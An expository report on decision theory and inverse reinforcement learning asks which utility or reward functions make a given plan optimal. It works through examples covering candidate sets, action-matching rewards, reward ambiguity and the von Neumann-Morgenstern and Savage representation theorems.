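# Which utility functions make a given plan optimal: existence theorems and their limits for specified sets

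## Plans, utility functions and three different existence claims

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists use these functions to find the best plan, but they also work in reverse, starting with a plan and asking which utility functions, if any, make it optimal. Many theorems address this reverse question, and a good number of them show that such a function always exists. These results leave open whether the plan is optimal under any function in a particular set that a theorist or designer specified beforehand.

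### The vocabulary

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the basic ideas with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella, an example that also illustrates most of the terms below. An *outcome* is anything the utility function assigns a number to. The walker has three possible outcomes: dry but encumbered, wet, and dry with free hands. A *lottery* is a probability distribution over outcomes. If the chance of rain is 0.6, leaving the umbrella at home is a lottery with a 0.6 chance of "wet" and a 0.4 chance of "dry with free hands". A *plan* is a rule that determines what the agent does in every situation it may meet, such as "take the umbrella if the sky is grey at eight, otherwise leave it". A single act is the simplest kind of plan. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial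 and error from numerical rewards, call a plan a *policy*.

The *expected utility* of a plan is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability under that plan:

EU(plan) = Σ p(outcome) × u(outcome)

Suppose the walker's utilities are 5 for being dry but carrying the umbrella, 0 for being wet and 10 for being dry with free hands. Taking the umbrella then gives a utility of 5 for certain, and leaving it gives an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.

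A plan is *optimal* if its expected utility is at least as high as that of every available alternative, and *uniquely optimal* if it is strictly higher. With the numbers above, taking the umbrella is uniquely optimal. If the 5 were a 4, the two acts would tie, and both would be optimal but neither uniquely. A utility function that gives every outcome zero makes every plan optimal, so a claim that a plan is optimal, but not uniquely optimal, may be true only for this trivial reason.

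A utility function *rationalises* a plan if the plan is optimal for it. The encyclopedia's second set of utilities is 4, 2 and 8 in place of 5, 0 and 10. The order of the three outcomes is the same, but taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4. The second function therefore rationalises leaving the umbrella, whereas the first rationalises taking it. So which plan is optimal depends on the sizes of the gaps between the utilities as well as their order. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive constant, or adding a constant to all of them, doesn't change which plan is optimal.

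The *candidate set* is the set of utility functions fixed before examining the plan. The two functions just given could form a candidate set. A *mixture* of utilities is a weighted average of given functions, with non-negative weights that sum to one. An equal mixture of the first and second umbrella functions gives utilities of 4.5, 1 and 9, so taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 4.5 compared with 4.2.

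The last term, *Markov reward*, comes from problems in which an agent acts repeatedly. It is a reward that depends only on the current state and action. For example, a robot might earn one point for every step it spends on its charging pad, whatever it did before. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) follow the standard practice of judging a policy by its *value*, the expected sum of such rewards with later ones discounted. With a discount factor of 0.9, a point that arrives after two steps adds 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 to the value.

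### Three claims about one plan

With these terms, it is possible to say three quite different things about a plan, all of which people express loosely as "there is a utility function that makes it optimal":

- The unrestricted claim: some utility function makes the plan optimal.
- The mixture claim: some mixture of the functions in the candidate set makes it optimal.
- The membership claim: some single function in the candidate set makes it optimal.

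A small example shows how the three claims differ. Two people are choosing a restaurant, and the candidate set contains one utility function for each of them. Option A is the first person's favourite, option B is the second person's, and option C is a compromise to which both assign the same utility, c.

| Option | First utility | Second utility | Mixture with weight w on the first |
|---|---|---|---|
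| A | 10 | 0 | 10w |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − w) |
| C | c | c | c |

If c = 6, A beats C by 10 to 6 under the first utility, and B beats C by 10 to 6 under the second, so the membership claim about C is false. The mixture claim is true. C does at least as well as A when 6 ≥ 10w, which means w ≤ 0.6, and at least as well as B when 6 ≥ 10(1 − w), which means w ≥ 0.4. C is therefore optimal for any weight from 0.4 to 0.6, and uniquely optimal strictly between those two weights.

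When c = 4, the same two conditions become w ≤ 0.4 and w ≥ 0.6, which no weight satisfies. A and B both score 5 at equal weights, and one of them scores more than 5 at any other weights, so C, which always scores 4, is never optimal. The geometric explanation for this starts from the fact that a coin toss between A and B is worth 5 to each person. The mixture claim is therefore false, which makes the membership claim false too. The unrestricted claim is still true, because a function that gives C one point and the other two options zero makes C uniquely optimal, even though that function has nothing to do with either person's tastes.

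The mixture claim holds from c = 5, where C only reaches a three-way tie, at equal weights. The membership claim holds from c = 10, where C ties with each person's favourite. The unrestricted claim holds at every c, because it does not depend on the table.

Each of the three claims implies the next. If a member of the candidate set makes a plan optimal, so does a mixture, because a mixture can put all its weight on that member. If a mixture makes the plan optimal, so does some utility function, because a mixture is itself a utility function. Neither converse holds in general, as c = 6 and c = 4 show.

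The exact weights matter less than whether any weights work. Suppose the second person multiplies her utilities by ten, so that B scores 100 on her scale and a compromise with c = 6 scores 60. Her choices stay the same, and C is still optimal for some mixtures, but the weight on the first utility must now be between about 0.87 and 0.94. Anyone who argues that "equal weights" are fair or natural therefore has to explain why the two scales are comparable.

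A candidate set can also be infinite and defined by its form, as when a designer admits every Markov reward. For this set the mixture and membership claims coincide, since the average of two Markov rewards (with the same discount factor) is another Markov reward. But the membership claim still differs from the unrestricted claim, because Abel and colleagues prove that there are tasks no Markov reward captures. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the comparison to seventeen ways of specifying an objective. All of them have expressive limits except a bare ranking of policies, which can express every objective by definition. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, suggest treating each such class as a language and asking whether it can express the behaviour of interest.

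The unrestricted claim is the easiest of the three to establish. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) cautions that a policy is "optimal" only relative to an objective function, and that for any given policy a theorist can construct an objective that it optimises. An existence proof that rests on more demanding conditions, such as axioms that an agent's preferences obey, may still not help anyone who needs the function itself. In *Constructing a utility function*, part of a textbook on planning, LaValle (2020) points out that proving existence gives no systematic way to construct the function, so designers mostly proceed by trial and error, checking the preferences as they go.

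### One function for each problem, or one function for all of them

A *decision problem* is a set of available options together with what follows from each. So far we have considered only one at a time, but with several, it matters whether "there is a utility function" comes before or after "every decision problem". "For every decision problem there is a utility function that rationalises the agent's choice" allows a different function for each problem. "There is a utility function that rationalises the agent's choice in every decision problem" is much stronger, because the same function must work for all of them.

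An example from Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, shows the gap. An academic in 1955 can choose among a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. He prefers the full post to the associate one because it carries more prestige for slightly less money, and he prefers the associate post to the assistant one for the same reason. But he prefers the assistant post to the full one because it pays a lot more. A utility function for any one of these choices is trivial to write, since it can assign 1 to the post he picks and 0 to the other. No single function fits all three choices, because it would have to assign the full post a higher number than the associate, the associate a higher number than the assistant, and the assistant a higher number than the full post, which is impossible.

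Expected utility theory, as Gustafsson states it, requires a single function u such that, for all lotteries X and Y, the agent weakly prefers X to Y exactly when X has at least as high an expected utility by u. The academic satisfies only the weaker condition, which lets u depend on X and Y.

The same reversal occurs in sequential problems, where it causes practical trouble. Abel and colleagues call a task *realisable* in an environment if some Markov reward gives the acceptable policies, and only those, the highest value there. They prove that a task can be realisable in each of several environments even though no single reward function realises it in all of them. For example, suppose the reward depends only on the state, and a designer wants a robot to pull the left of two levers. In one building the left lever opens the red room and the right lever opens the blue room, while in another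 building the levers are wired the other way round. Rewarding the robot for being in the red room works in the first building, and rewarding it for being in the blue room works in the second. A single reward that worked in both would have to rank each room above the other, which is impossible. Abel and colleagues conclude that a designer must know precisely which environment the agent will inhabit, since uncertainty about it may rule out a suitable reward.

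Observing more problems also narrows down which function an agent could have. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers agents whose utility depends on the total reward they collect, and constructs a problem in which two different utility functions both make an expert's policy optimal. For any margin up to 0.1, some other policy is within that margin of optimal under the first function but at least 1 below optimal under the second. So even complete knowledge of the expert's behaviour in that problem cannot settle which of the two functions to use in the next. The paper then proves that only one utility function in the class remains if the observer knows all the deterministic optimal policies for every possible combination of environment and reward, given at least three states, two actions and two time steps. No one has data that complete, and real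 evidence lies somewhere between one problem and all of them.

### What counts as an outcome

For the crossed-wires robot, one reward works in both buildings if the designer may attach it to the act of pulling the left lever. This changes only what the function may score, not the levers or the rooms. The choice of what the function may score comes before any theorem applies, and it can determine whether an existence claim is true.

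A runner leaves home, circles a lake and returns. If outcomes are final states, clockwise and anticlockwise runs have the same outcome (home, tired), so every utility function gives them the same score and neither can be uniquely optimal. If outcomes are whole histories, a utility function can give one point to the clockwise history and zero to every other. The restaurant example also had a hidden premise about outcomes. Giving C one point and the others zero works because C is a separate restaurant. If C were instead a coin toss between A and B, and outcomes recorded only where the two people eat, C's expected utility would be the average of A's and B's under every utility function. An average cannot exceed both of its components, so the toss could be uniquely optimal only if the outcome also recorded that it took place.

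The academic's cycle also disappears if outcomes are made richer, so that each one records the rejected post as well as the accepted one. "The full post, having turned down the associate one" and "the full post, passed over for the assistant one" are then different outcomes and may have different utilities. Whether this is legitimate is disputed. Gustafsson defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. On that definition, the rejected post makes a difference only if the academic cares about what he turned down, and his three choices do not show whether he does.

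Coherence is easiest to satisfy when the outcomes are entire histories and the observer sees only one. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes that any history of behaviour is then consistent with the agent's being coherent, since the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above all others. Using only final states as outcomes is too restrictive, because it leaves out how the agent got there, which people often care about (whether someone won an election or stole it, for example). Markov rewards fall between the two, scoring each step of a history without regard to the steps before it. Abel and colleagues give a practical reason for using them: the number of possible histories grows so fast with their length that it is unclear whether an agent could learn from rewards that depend on entire histories.

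## Existence by construction: a utility function can be written for any plan

The most direct way to prove that a plan is optimal for some utility function is to write such a function down. For an agent that acts repeatedly, one such function gives a reward of 0 to every action the plan allows and −1 to every other action. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses this reward to prove that any policy, in any environment, is optimal for some Markov reward.

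### The action-matching reward

A policy may choose at random, so let π(a|s) stand for the probability that policy π takes action a in state s. The reward is then

R(s, a) = 0 if π(a|s) > 0, and −1 otherwise.

The reward at each step is at most 0, so no policy has a value above 0. Policy π never takes an action with reward −1, so its value is 0 and π is optimal. The argument does not depend on the discount factor or on where the actions lead, so it holds in every environment.

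Another policy ties with π only if it never takes an action that π avoids. If π is deterministic, it takes a single action in each state, so Skalse and colleagues conclude that it is the only optimal policy. Strictly, though, a policy that differs from π only in states the agent never reaches also scores 0. A policy that randomises cannot be uniquely optimal under any Markov reward. If choosing randomly between two actions is optimal, the two must be equally good, so always taking one of them is also optimal.

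Skalse and colleagues also describe a tiny environment with two states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.5, which is enough to check the proof by hand. Picture the states as the hall and the kitchen of a house, and the actions as two buttons that a robot can press. Button H takes the robot to the hall, or keeps it there, and button K does the same for the kitchen. Take the plan "always change rooms", which means pressing K in the hall and H in the kitchen. The action-matching reward is 0 for these two presses and −1 for the other two. There are four deterministic policies, with these values:

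| Policy | Starting in the hall | Starting in the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Always change rooms | 0 | 0 |
| Always press H | −2 | −1 |
| Always press K | −1 | −2 |
| Never change rooms | −2 | −2 |

A robot that never changes rooms gets −1 at every step, for a discounted total of −1 − 0.5 − 0.25 − … = −2. A robot that starts in the kitchen and always presses H gets 0 for moving to the hall and −1 at every step after that, for a discounted total of −1. Changing rooms at every step is uniquely optimal, as the proof shows.

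A constant reward, like a utility function of zero everywhere, also makes the plan optimal, but only because it makes every plan optimal. Skalse and colleagues call a reward trivial when it gives all the policies under consideration the same value. The action-matching reward is not trivial in this sense, so dismissing it requires a different objection.

### All the rewards that rationalise a policy

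The constant reward and the action-matching reward belong to a much larger set of rewards that make a given policy optimal. Ng and Russell (2000) characterised this whole set in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward from observed, optimal behaviour, and they identified the size of the set as a central difficulty, which they called degeneracy.

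One-step departures from a plan are enough to test whether a reward makes it optimal. Let V(s) be the value of following the plan from state s, and let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a once in s and following the plan from then on. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) state in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* that a reward makes the plan optimal exactly when Q(s, a) = V(s) for every action the plan takes and Q(s, a) ≤ V(s) for every action it does not take. If the plan is deterministic and the inequalities are all strict, it is the only optimal plan.

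This is a test that one can apply to a reward already in hand. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls it an implicit description and contrasts it with an explicit one, due to Metelli and colleagues (2021), which generates every member of the set. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, write the explicit form as

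r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s, a) V(s′) + A(s, a),

where γ is the discount factor and p(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. V can be any list of numbers, one for each state. A(s, a) must be 0 for the actions that the plan takes, and can be 0 or any negative number for the others.

Adding the discounted value of the next state to both sides cancels the sum over s′ and leaves Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a). Actions in the plan are therefore worth exactly V(s), and other actions are worth that much or less. The V terms don't affect which plan is best, because each step subtracts the discounted V of the next state and the following step adds it back, so every policy gains only V of its starting state from these terms. Researchers call adding such terms *reward shaping*. The preference for the plan comes entirely from A, which measures how much the agent loses each time it departs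 from the plan.

Setting V to 0 everywhere and every penalty to −1 gives the action-matching reward. Setting V to the same number everywhere and every penalty to 0 gives a constant reward. Other choices produce rewards that look nothing like the plan. In the two-room house, keep the penalties at −1 but set V to 4 in the hall and 0 in the kitchen:

| Room | Button | Leads to | Action-matching reward | Shaped reward |
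|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | K | Kitchen | 0 | 4 |
| Hall | H | Hall | −1 | 1 |
| Kitchen | H | Hall | 0 | −2 |
| Kitchen | K | Kitchen | −1 | −1 |

In the kitchen, the shaped reward is higher for staying (−1) than for leaving (−2). Leaving is still optimal because the robot receives a reward of 4 on its next move. An observer who saw only the kitchen rewards would probably guess the wrong plan.

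The set is also large geometrically. A reward for this house is a list of four numbers, and the explicit form has four adjustable numbers, two values of V and two penalties. So the rewards that fit the plan fill a solid region of the four-dimensional space of rewards. To select one, Ng and Russell chose the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from other policies, which they offered as a natural heuristic.

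Extra evidence can shrink the region. Poiani and colleagues suppose that the observer also watches weaker agents, such as amateur racing drivers alongside a professional, and knows a limit on how far each falls short. Suppose a second robot never changes rooms, and its value from either room is at most 1 below the best possible. It incurs its room's penalty at every step, and the discounted total is twice that penalty, so neither room's penalty can be larger than 0.5. This evidence limits A only for actions that the weaker agent takes and the optimal one avoids, and it does not limit V.

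### When the agent may plan badly

Everything so far assumes that the agent is optimal, which is a poor assumption about people. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop it in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by an unknown reward and an unknown *planner*, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and errors. A planner and reward pair fits the person if the planner, applied to the reward, returns the policy the person follows.

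If any planner is allowed, every reward is compatible with every policy. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this with a planner that returns the observed policy whatever reward it receives, and they call the proof trivial. For example, a chess player who loses every game may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and playing well.

The natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, and show that this doesn't help. They give three pairs that fit any deterministic policy:

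- a planner that always returns the observed policy, with a reward of zero;
- a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with the action-matching reward;
- an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of the action-matching reward.

A short program can build each of these from the policy. No pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy, since applying the planner to the reward yields the policy. So all three are about as simple as any fitting pair can be. A more troubling rival reverses the sign of the reward in the intended pair and has the planner reverse it back before planning. This leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds only a few symbols to the program, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

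These results depend on the programming language being a reasonable one, because a contrived language could encode the intended pair as a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this qualification, which seems mild because a change of sign or a search for the largest number can be written very briefly in ordinary languages. Their further claim, that the intended pair is considerably *more* complex than the three simple ones, is a conjecture. They support it by pointing to how much detail an account of human bias must contain. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full planner would have to include the size of each such effect. The conjecture is plausible, and the sign-reversal result does not depend on it.

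Watching the person in more environments may not help either, because reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward gives the same behavior in every environment. A machine that acts on someone's behalf can therefore do badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017) to show that, for any policy the machine follows, there is a reward under which its shortfall is at least half the worst possible.

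Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Because people often agree when they judge one another's aims and mistakes, they infer that people must share assumptions of this kind, which go beyond simplicity and were not learned from observation. In this report's terms, a normative assumption about rewards is a restriction on the candidate set.

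### What the construction establishes

The action-matching reward proves that following any plan is consistent with maximising some reward. Knowing that some reward rationalises an agent's behaviour therefore does not rule out anything the agent might have done. Critics of coherence arguments rely on this point.

The construction also doesn't help anyone find a good plan. To write an action-matching reward for a chess program, a designer would already need to know the right move in every position, and would have to copy each one into the reward. A reward of one point for a win is far shorter and leaves the program to work out the moves. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a reward usually describes a task much more succinctly than a policy does, and this is a common reason for wanting one. An action-matching reward lacks that advantage because it only restates the policy.

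The theorem also can't be used to predict behaviour in a new environment, because it allows a different reward for each one. A prediction requires assuming that the old reward still applies, and it then depends heavily on which reward in the set is chosen. In the two-room house, the action-matching and shaped rewards both make it optimal to always change rooms. Suppose someone swaps the wires, so that H now leads to the kitchen and K to the hall, and each press keeps its old reward. With the action-matching reward, the robot still presses K in the hall and H in the kitchen, so it now never changes rooms. With the shaped reward, pressing K in the hall earns 4 at every step, so a robot that starts in the kitchen presses K to get to the hall and then stays there.

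Lazzati and Metelli's work suggests that a sensible observer could pick the action-matching reward out of the whole set. They ask what to do in a new environment when the demonstrations are the only information available, and propose to minimise the average loss over the rewards that fit. The full set of these rewards is unbounded and has no average, so they limit the size of the values and penalties. For a deterministic expert, the average of the remaining rewards is, after rescaling, 1 for the action the expert takes in each state it visits and 0 for every other action there, which is the action-matching reward up to a constant.

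Lazzati and Metelli tested it on a ten-by-ten grid where the expert moves right for a few steps and then stops. In the new grid the arrow actions are reversed, so "right" leads left. A policy planned with the average reward still tends to repeat the expert's actions in the cells the expert visited. That is a defensible default for an observer who knows nothing else, but an expert heading for a particular cell would have acted differently.

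The claim does gain some content when one reward must work for several problems. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) study agents whose objective includes a bonus for keeping their choices random. Observing such an agent pursue the same reward with two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can resolve much of the ambiguity about its reward.

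### Where the construction fails

The action-matching reward has to depend on the action. Ng and Russell's original condition, by contrast, concerns rewards that depend only on the state, and for these the construction is unavailable. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition from the comparison of Q and V. The reward for the current state is the same whichever action the agent takes, so it drops out and only the next state matters. The plan is optimal exactly when its action leads, in every state, to a next state with at least as high an expected V as any other action would. V is itself a linear function of the rewards, so the condition amounts to a finite list of linear inequalities:

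(P_π(s) − P_a(s)) (I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every state s and action a.

Here P_a(s) lists the probabilities of the next states after action a in state s, and P_π(s) lists them under the plan. P_π is the matrix whose rows are the lists P_π(s), and I is the identity matrix. The expression (I − γP_π)⁻¹R equals V.

For the plan of always changing rooms, the inequality for the hall requires V(kitchen) to be at least as high as V(hall), and the inequality for the kitchen requires the reverse, so the two values must be equal. With a discount factor of 0.5, V(kitchen) − V(hall) is two thirds of R(kitchen) − R(hall), so the rewards must be equal too. The plan is therefore optimal only if the reward is constant, in which case every plan is optimal.

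Komanduru and Honorio show in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that this is one of three cases. Leaving constant rewards aside, a policy may have no state-only reward that makes it optimal, only rewards under which it ties with some alternative, or rewards under which it is strictly better. "Always go to the hall" is strictly better whenever the hall has a higher reward than the kitchen. For an example of a tie, suppose the robot can also reach an attic from anywhere, and the plan is to alternate between the hall and the kitchen, going to the hall if it starts in the attic. A reward of −1 for being in the attic makes this plan optimal, but staying in the hall is just as good. Komanduru and Honorio point out that small errors in estimated transition probabilities can turn a tie into either of the other cases, and that no finite amount of data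 rules this out.

The same problem arises when a plan depends on history. Suppose the robot alternates between two steps in the hall and two in the kitchen. In each room it sometimes stays and sometimes leaves, depending on how long it has been there. A Markov reward that makes this plan optimal must make both buttons equally good in both rooms, and then every plan is optimal. A reward that also depends on history can make the plan uniquely optimal by giving −1 for any departure from the schedule. Skalse and colleagues credit Leike and colleagues (2018) with a result of this kind, for policies and rewards that may both depend on the past. To make a plan uniquely optimal in this way, the reward must be able to vary with everything that the plan varies with. This is still not enough when a designer wants several chosen policies, and no others, to be optimal.

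## Existence from axioms: the representation theorems

The action-matching reward fits any plan because it places no conditions on the agent. A representation theorem relies on strong conditions, namely that the agent has preferences over a whole range of options and that these preferences obey certain axioms. When these conditions hold, one utility function accounts for the agent's choices in every decision problem built from those options. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved the best known of these theorems in 1947.

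### From four axioms to a utility function

To *weakly prefer* one lottery to another is to prefer it or to be indifferent between the two. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, state the four axioms in these terms, for any lotteries A, B and C:

- Completeness: the agent weakly prefers A to B, or B to A, or both.
- Transitivity: if the agent weakly prefers A to B and B to C, it weakly prefers A to C.
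- Independence: for any probability p strictly between 0 and 1, the agent weakly prefers A to B exactly when it weakly prefers pA + (1 − p)C to pB + (1 − p)C.
- Continuity: if the agent weakly prefers A to B and B to C, there is a probability p at which it is indifferent between B and pA + (1 − p)C.

Completeness allows indifference but not the absence of any preference, and some later theorems do not assume it. Bowling and colleagues illustrate independence with two coins that have the same chance of landing heads. One gives an apple on heads and the other a banana, and both give chocolate on tails. Someone who prefers apples to bananas must prefer the first coin, however small the chance of heads.

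The proof constructs the utility function from the agent's preferences. For the walker with the umbrella, being dry with free hands is best and being wet is worst, so these outcomes get utilities 1 and 0. Being dry but encumbered lies in between. To find its utility, we compare having that outcome for certain with a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The walker prefers the lottery if p is close to 1 and the certain outcome if p is close to 0, and continuity guarantees a value of p at which he is indifferent. If that value is 0.7, the utility of being dry but encumbered is 0.7.

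Suppose a lottery gives a 0.5 chance of "dry but encumbered", a 0.3 chance of "dry with free hands" and a 0.2 chance of "wet". Independence lets us replace the middle outcome with the 0.7 lottery, since the walker is indifferent between them. That leaves a lottery between the best and worst outcomes, with a 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 = 0.65 chance of the best. This is also the expected utility of the original lottery. In this way, every lottery reduces to some chance of the best outcome, and independence implies that a higher chance is better. So expected utility ranks the lotteries exactly as the walker does.

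The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. With 10 and 0, or 8 and 2, the same walker's utilities would be different numbers, just as a temperature has different values in Celsius and Fahrenheit. The middle outcome would still lie 0.7 of the way from the worst to the best. The first of the encyclopedia's two umbrella functions places it halfway, and the second places it a third of the way.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage started instead with acts whose results depend on an unknown state of the world, such as whether it rains. He derived both a utility function and the probabilities from preferences over these acts. *Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026) identifies Savage's addition as the result that a probability distribution can encode how the acts depend on the unknown state. The probabilities come from preferences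 between bets. If the walker would rather bet on rain than on a fair coin landing heads, for the same prize, his probability of rain is above one half.

This inference works only if the prize is worth the same to him whether or not it rains. If the prize is a raincoat, he may bet on rain even if he thinks rain is unlikely. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, note that the standard theorems give utilities that do not vary with the state of the world, and so cannot correctly describe people whose utilities do vary.

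### A ranking of every lottery

The premise of the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is a ranking of all possible lotteries, of which there are infinitely many even with three outcomes. A single plan supplies far less. Suppose an observer knows only that an agent chose B for certain over an even chance of A or C. If the agent maximises expected utility, then

u(B) ≥ (u(A) + u(C)) / 2.

The utilities (1, 0.5, 0), (1, 0.9, 0), (0, 0.6, 1) and (0, 1, 0) for (A, B, C) all satisfy this inequality, and so does any constant function. The observer therefore cannot tell which of the three outcomes the agent likes best. Learning that A is the best and C the worst would narrow u(B) to between 0.5 and 1, on a scale where A is 1 and C is 0. Each further choice between B and some chance of A can narrow the range again, but only finding the exact chance at which the agent is indifferent reduces it to one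 number.

Even the full ranking may yield a utility function other than the one intended. The blog essay *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* considers an agent whose utility is stipulated, for instance as the amount of money she has. It asks whether she violates one of the axioms if her ranking of lotteries departs from expected utility calculated with that function. It tentatively answers no, and an example confirms this. Suppose she ranks lotteries by the expected *square root* of the money. She prefers £100 for certain to an even chance of £256 or nothing, because 10 is more than 8, although the gamble is worth £128 on average. She obeys all four axioms, and the theorem gives the square root as her utility function.

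Suppose a designer's candidate set contains two functions, the amount of money and its square. Both favour the gamble, and so does every mixture of them. The membership and mixture claims about her choice are therefore false, even though her preferences are coherent.

### Redescribing the outcomes

An agent may appear to violate an axiom only because the observer has described the outcomes too coarsely. In a standard example, a mother has one sweet and two children, Ann and Ben. She is indifferent between giving it to Ann and giving it to Ben, but she would rather toss a coin than do either. As with the coin toss between two restaurants, no utility function fits unless the outcomes also record the toss. Once they do, "Ann gets it by a fair toss" can have a higher utility than "Ann gets it by her mother's choice", and the mother's preferences no longer violate the axiom.

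The same device removed the cycle in the academic's preferences among three posts. It seems able to remove any violation, since no two choices are alike in every detail.

The philosopher John Broome built an argument about reason and desire on this fact. Followers of David Hume hold that no single preference is irrational on its own. Moderate Humeans add that preferences must be consistent with one another, for example by being transitive. Broome replies that transitivity rules out nothing if people may redescribe outcomes freely, so the moderate view becomes an extreme one that permits any set of preferences. He finds the extreme view so unattractive that he concludes reason must constrain preferences directly. He proposes that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. The mother passes this test if fairness is a good reason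 for a preference. Someone with cyclic preferences among an apple, a pear and a plum does not pass merely by insisting that a plum offered beside an apple differs from a plum offered beside a pear.

Humeans cannot accept Broome's rule, and would have to let the agent's own concerns decide which outcomes differ. Dreier (1996), in *Rational preference*, finds Humeanism very attractive, but the blog essay credits him with explaining a difficulty it creates. If outcomes may include anything an agent cares about, some of the lotteries that the theorem needs are no longer well defined. For example, the theorem assumes that the mother can compare getting any outcome for certain with any lottery. One such outcome would be "Ann gets it by a fair toss", but if Ann was certain to get the sweet, the toss was not fair. There is no reason to expect the mother to have preferences about an impossible option,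 and without them we cannot begin to construct her utility function. Redescribing the outcomes therefore makes her actual choice consistent with the axioms, but leaves her without the full ranking that the theorem requires.

*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) offers a different reply to Broome. According to this article, standard decision theory assumes that the description of a problem already captures everything relevant to the agent. The theory therefore does not determine which descriptions are legitimate, and moderate Humeans need a separate theory for that. This seems right, but it concedes a good deal to Broome, because the axioms exclude no behaviour until someone settles what the outcomes record.

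### Whether the function describes the agent's mind

If the outcomes are settled and the axioms hold, the agent's preferences match those of a possible expected utility maximiser. Meacham and Weisberg argue that the agent may still not be one. Similarly, a bank machine can be represented as a tireless human teller without being human.

Their main example is Sherlock Holmes, who starts out as an expected utility maximiser. A blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but doesn't change his preferences, meaning his dispositions to choose. He now wants to put Irene Adler in peril and is confident that a certain act would do so, yet he still chooses the act that keeps her safe. Because his preferences haven't changed, the theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, which no longer match what he believes and desires.

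The best defence is probably that this Holmes is impossible. If beliefs and desires just are the states that explain what people choose, a man who reliably protects Irene doesn't want to harm her. Meacham and Weisberg point out that this defence adds an assumption to the theorem. If the assumption is empirical, the evidence counts against it. People give in to temptation when they know it is against their interest, and many who know that cockroaches are harmless would rather leave the room than brush one off the desk. Meacham and Weisberg argue that if the assumption is instead true by definition, the resulting account of belief and desire is uninteresting.

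One can also defend the theorem by claiming less for it. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, concludes only that an agent that satisfies the axioms behaves *as if* it were maximising expected utility. He also finds it increasingly useful to take the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" towards AI agents, which means attributing goals and beliefs to them because doing so helps to predict them. Holmes's old utilities still predict his choices and mislead only about other things that depend on his beliefs and desires, such as what he would confess to a friend. The as-if reading is enough to ask whether some function makes a plan optimal, but not to learn from that function what the agent wants.

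Meacham and Weisberg extend the objection to the usual argument that people *ought* to maximise expected utility. Its premises are that people ought to obey the axioms and that anyone who obeys them maximises expected utility. After the blow, Holmes obeys every axiom but fails to maximise the expectation of his own utilities. The philosophers David Christensen and Lyle Zynda have tried to defend the theorems' importance without assuming that preferences reveal beliefs and desires, though Meacham and Weisberg consider these attempts unsuccessful.

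### Axioms for agents that act repeatedly

For agents that act repeatedly, designers want rewards that they can hand out step by step, and the four axioms almost provide them. Bowling and colleagues examine the *reward hypothesis* of Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, which holds that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. Their outcomes are finite histories of observations and actions, and they assume a ranking of all lotteries over such histories. The four axioms then give each history h a utility u(h), and the reward for a further step t is simply the utility it adds:

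r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h).

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But the reward for one step can depend on everything that came before, so computing it generally requires a complete memory of the past.

To obtain a Markov reward instead, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. It concerns what happens to the difference between two histories, A and B, when the same step t comes before both. In terms of utilities, the axiom is

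u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B)),

where γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1. The initial step may shrink the difference between what follows, but it must shrink all such differences by the same factor. Bowling and colleagues manage to state this as an indifference between lotteries, without mentioning utilities. If γ(t) is 1, for instance, the agent faces an even chance of A or B and doesn't care which of them has t in front of it.

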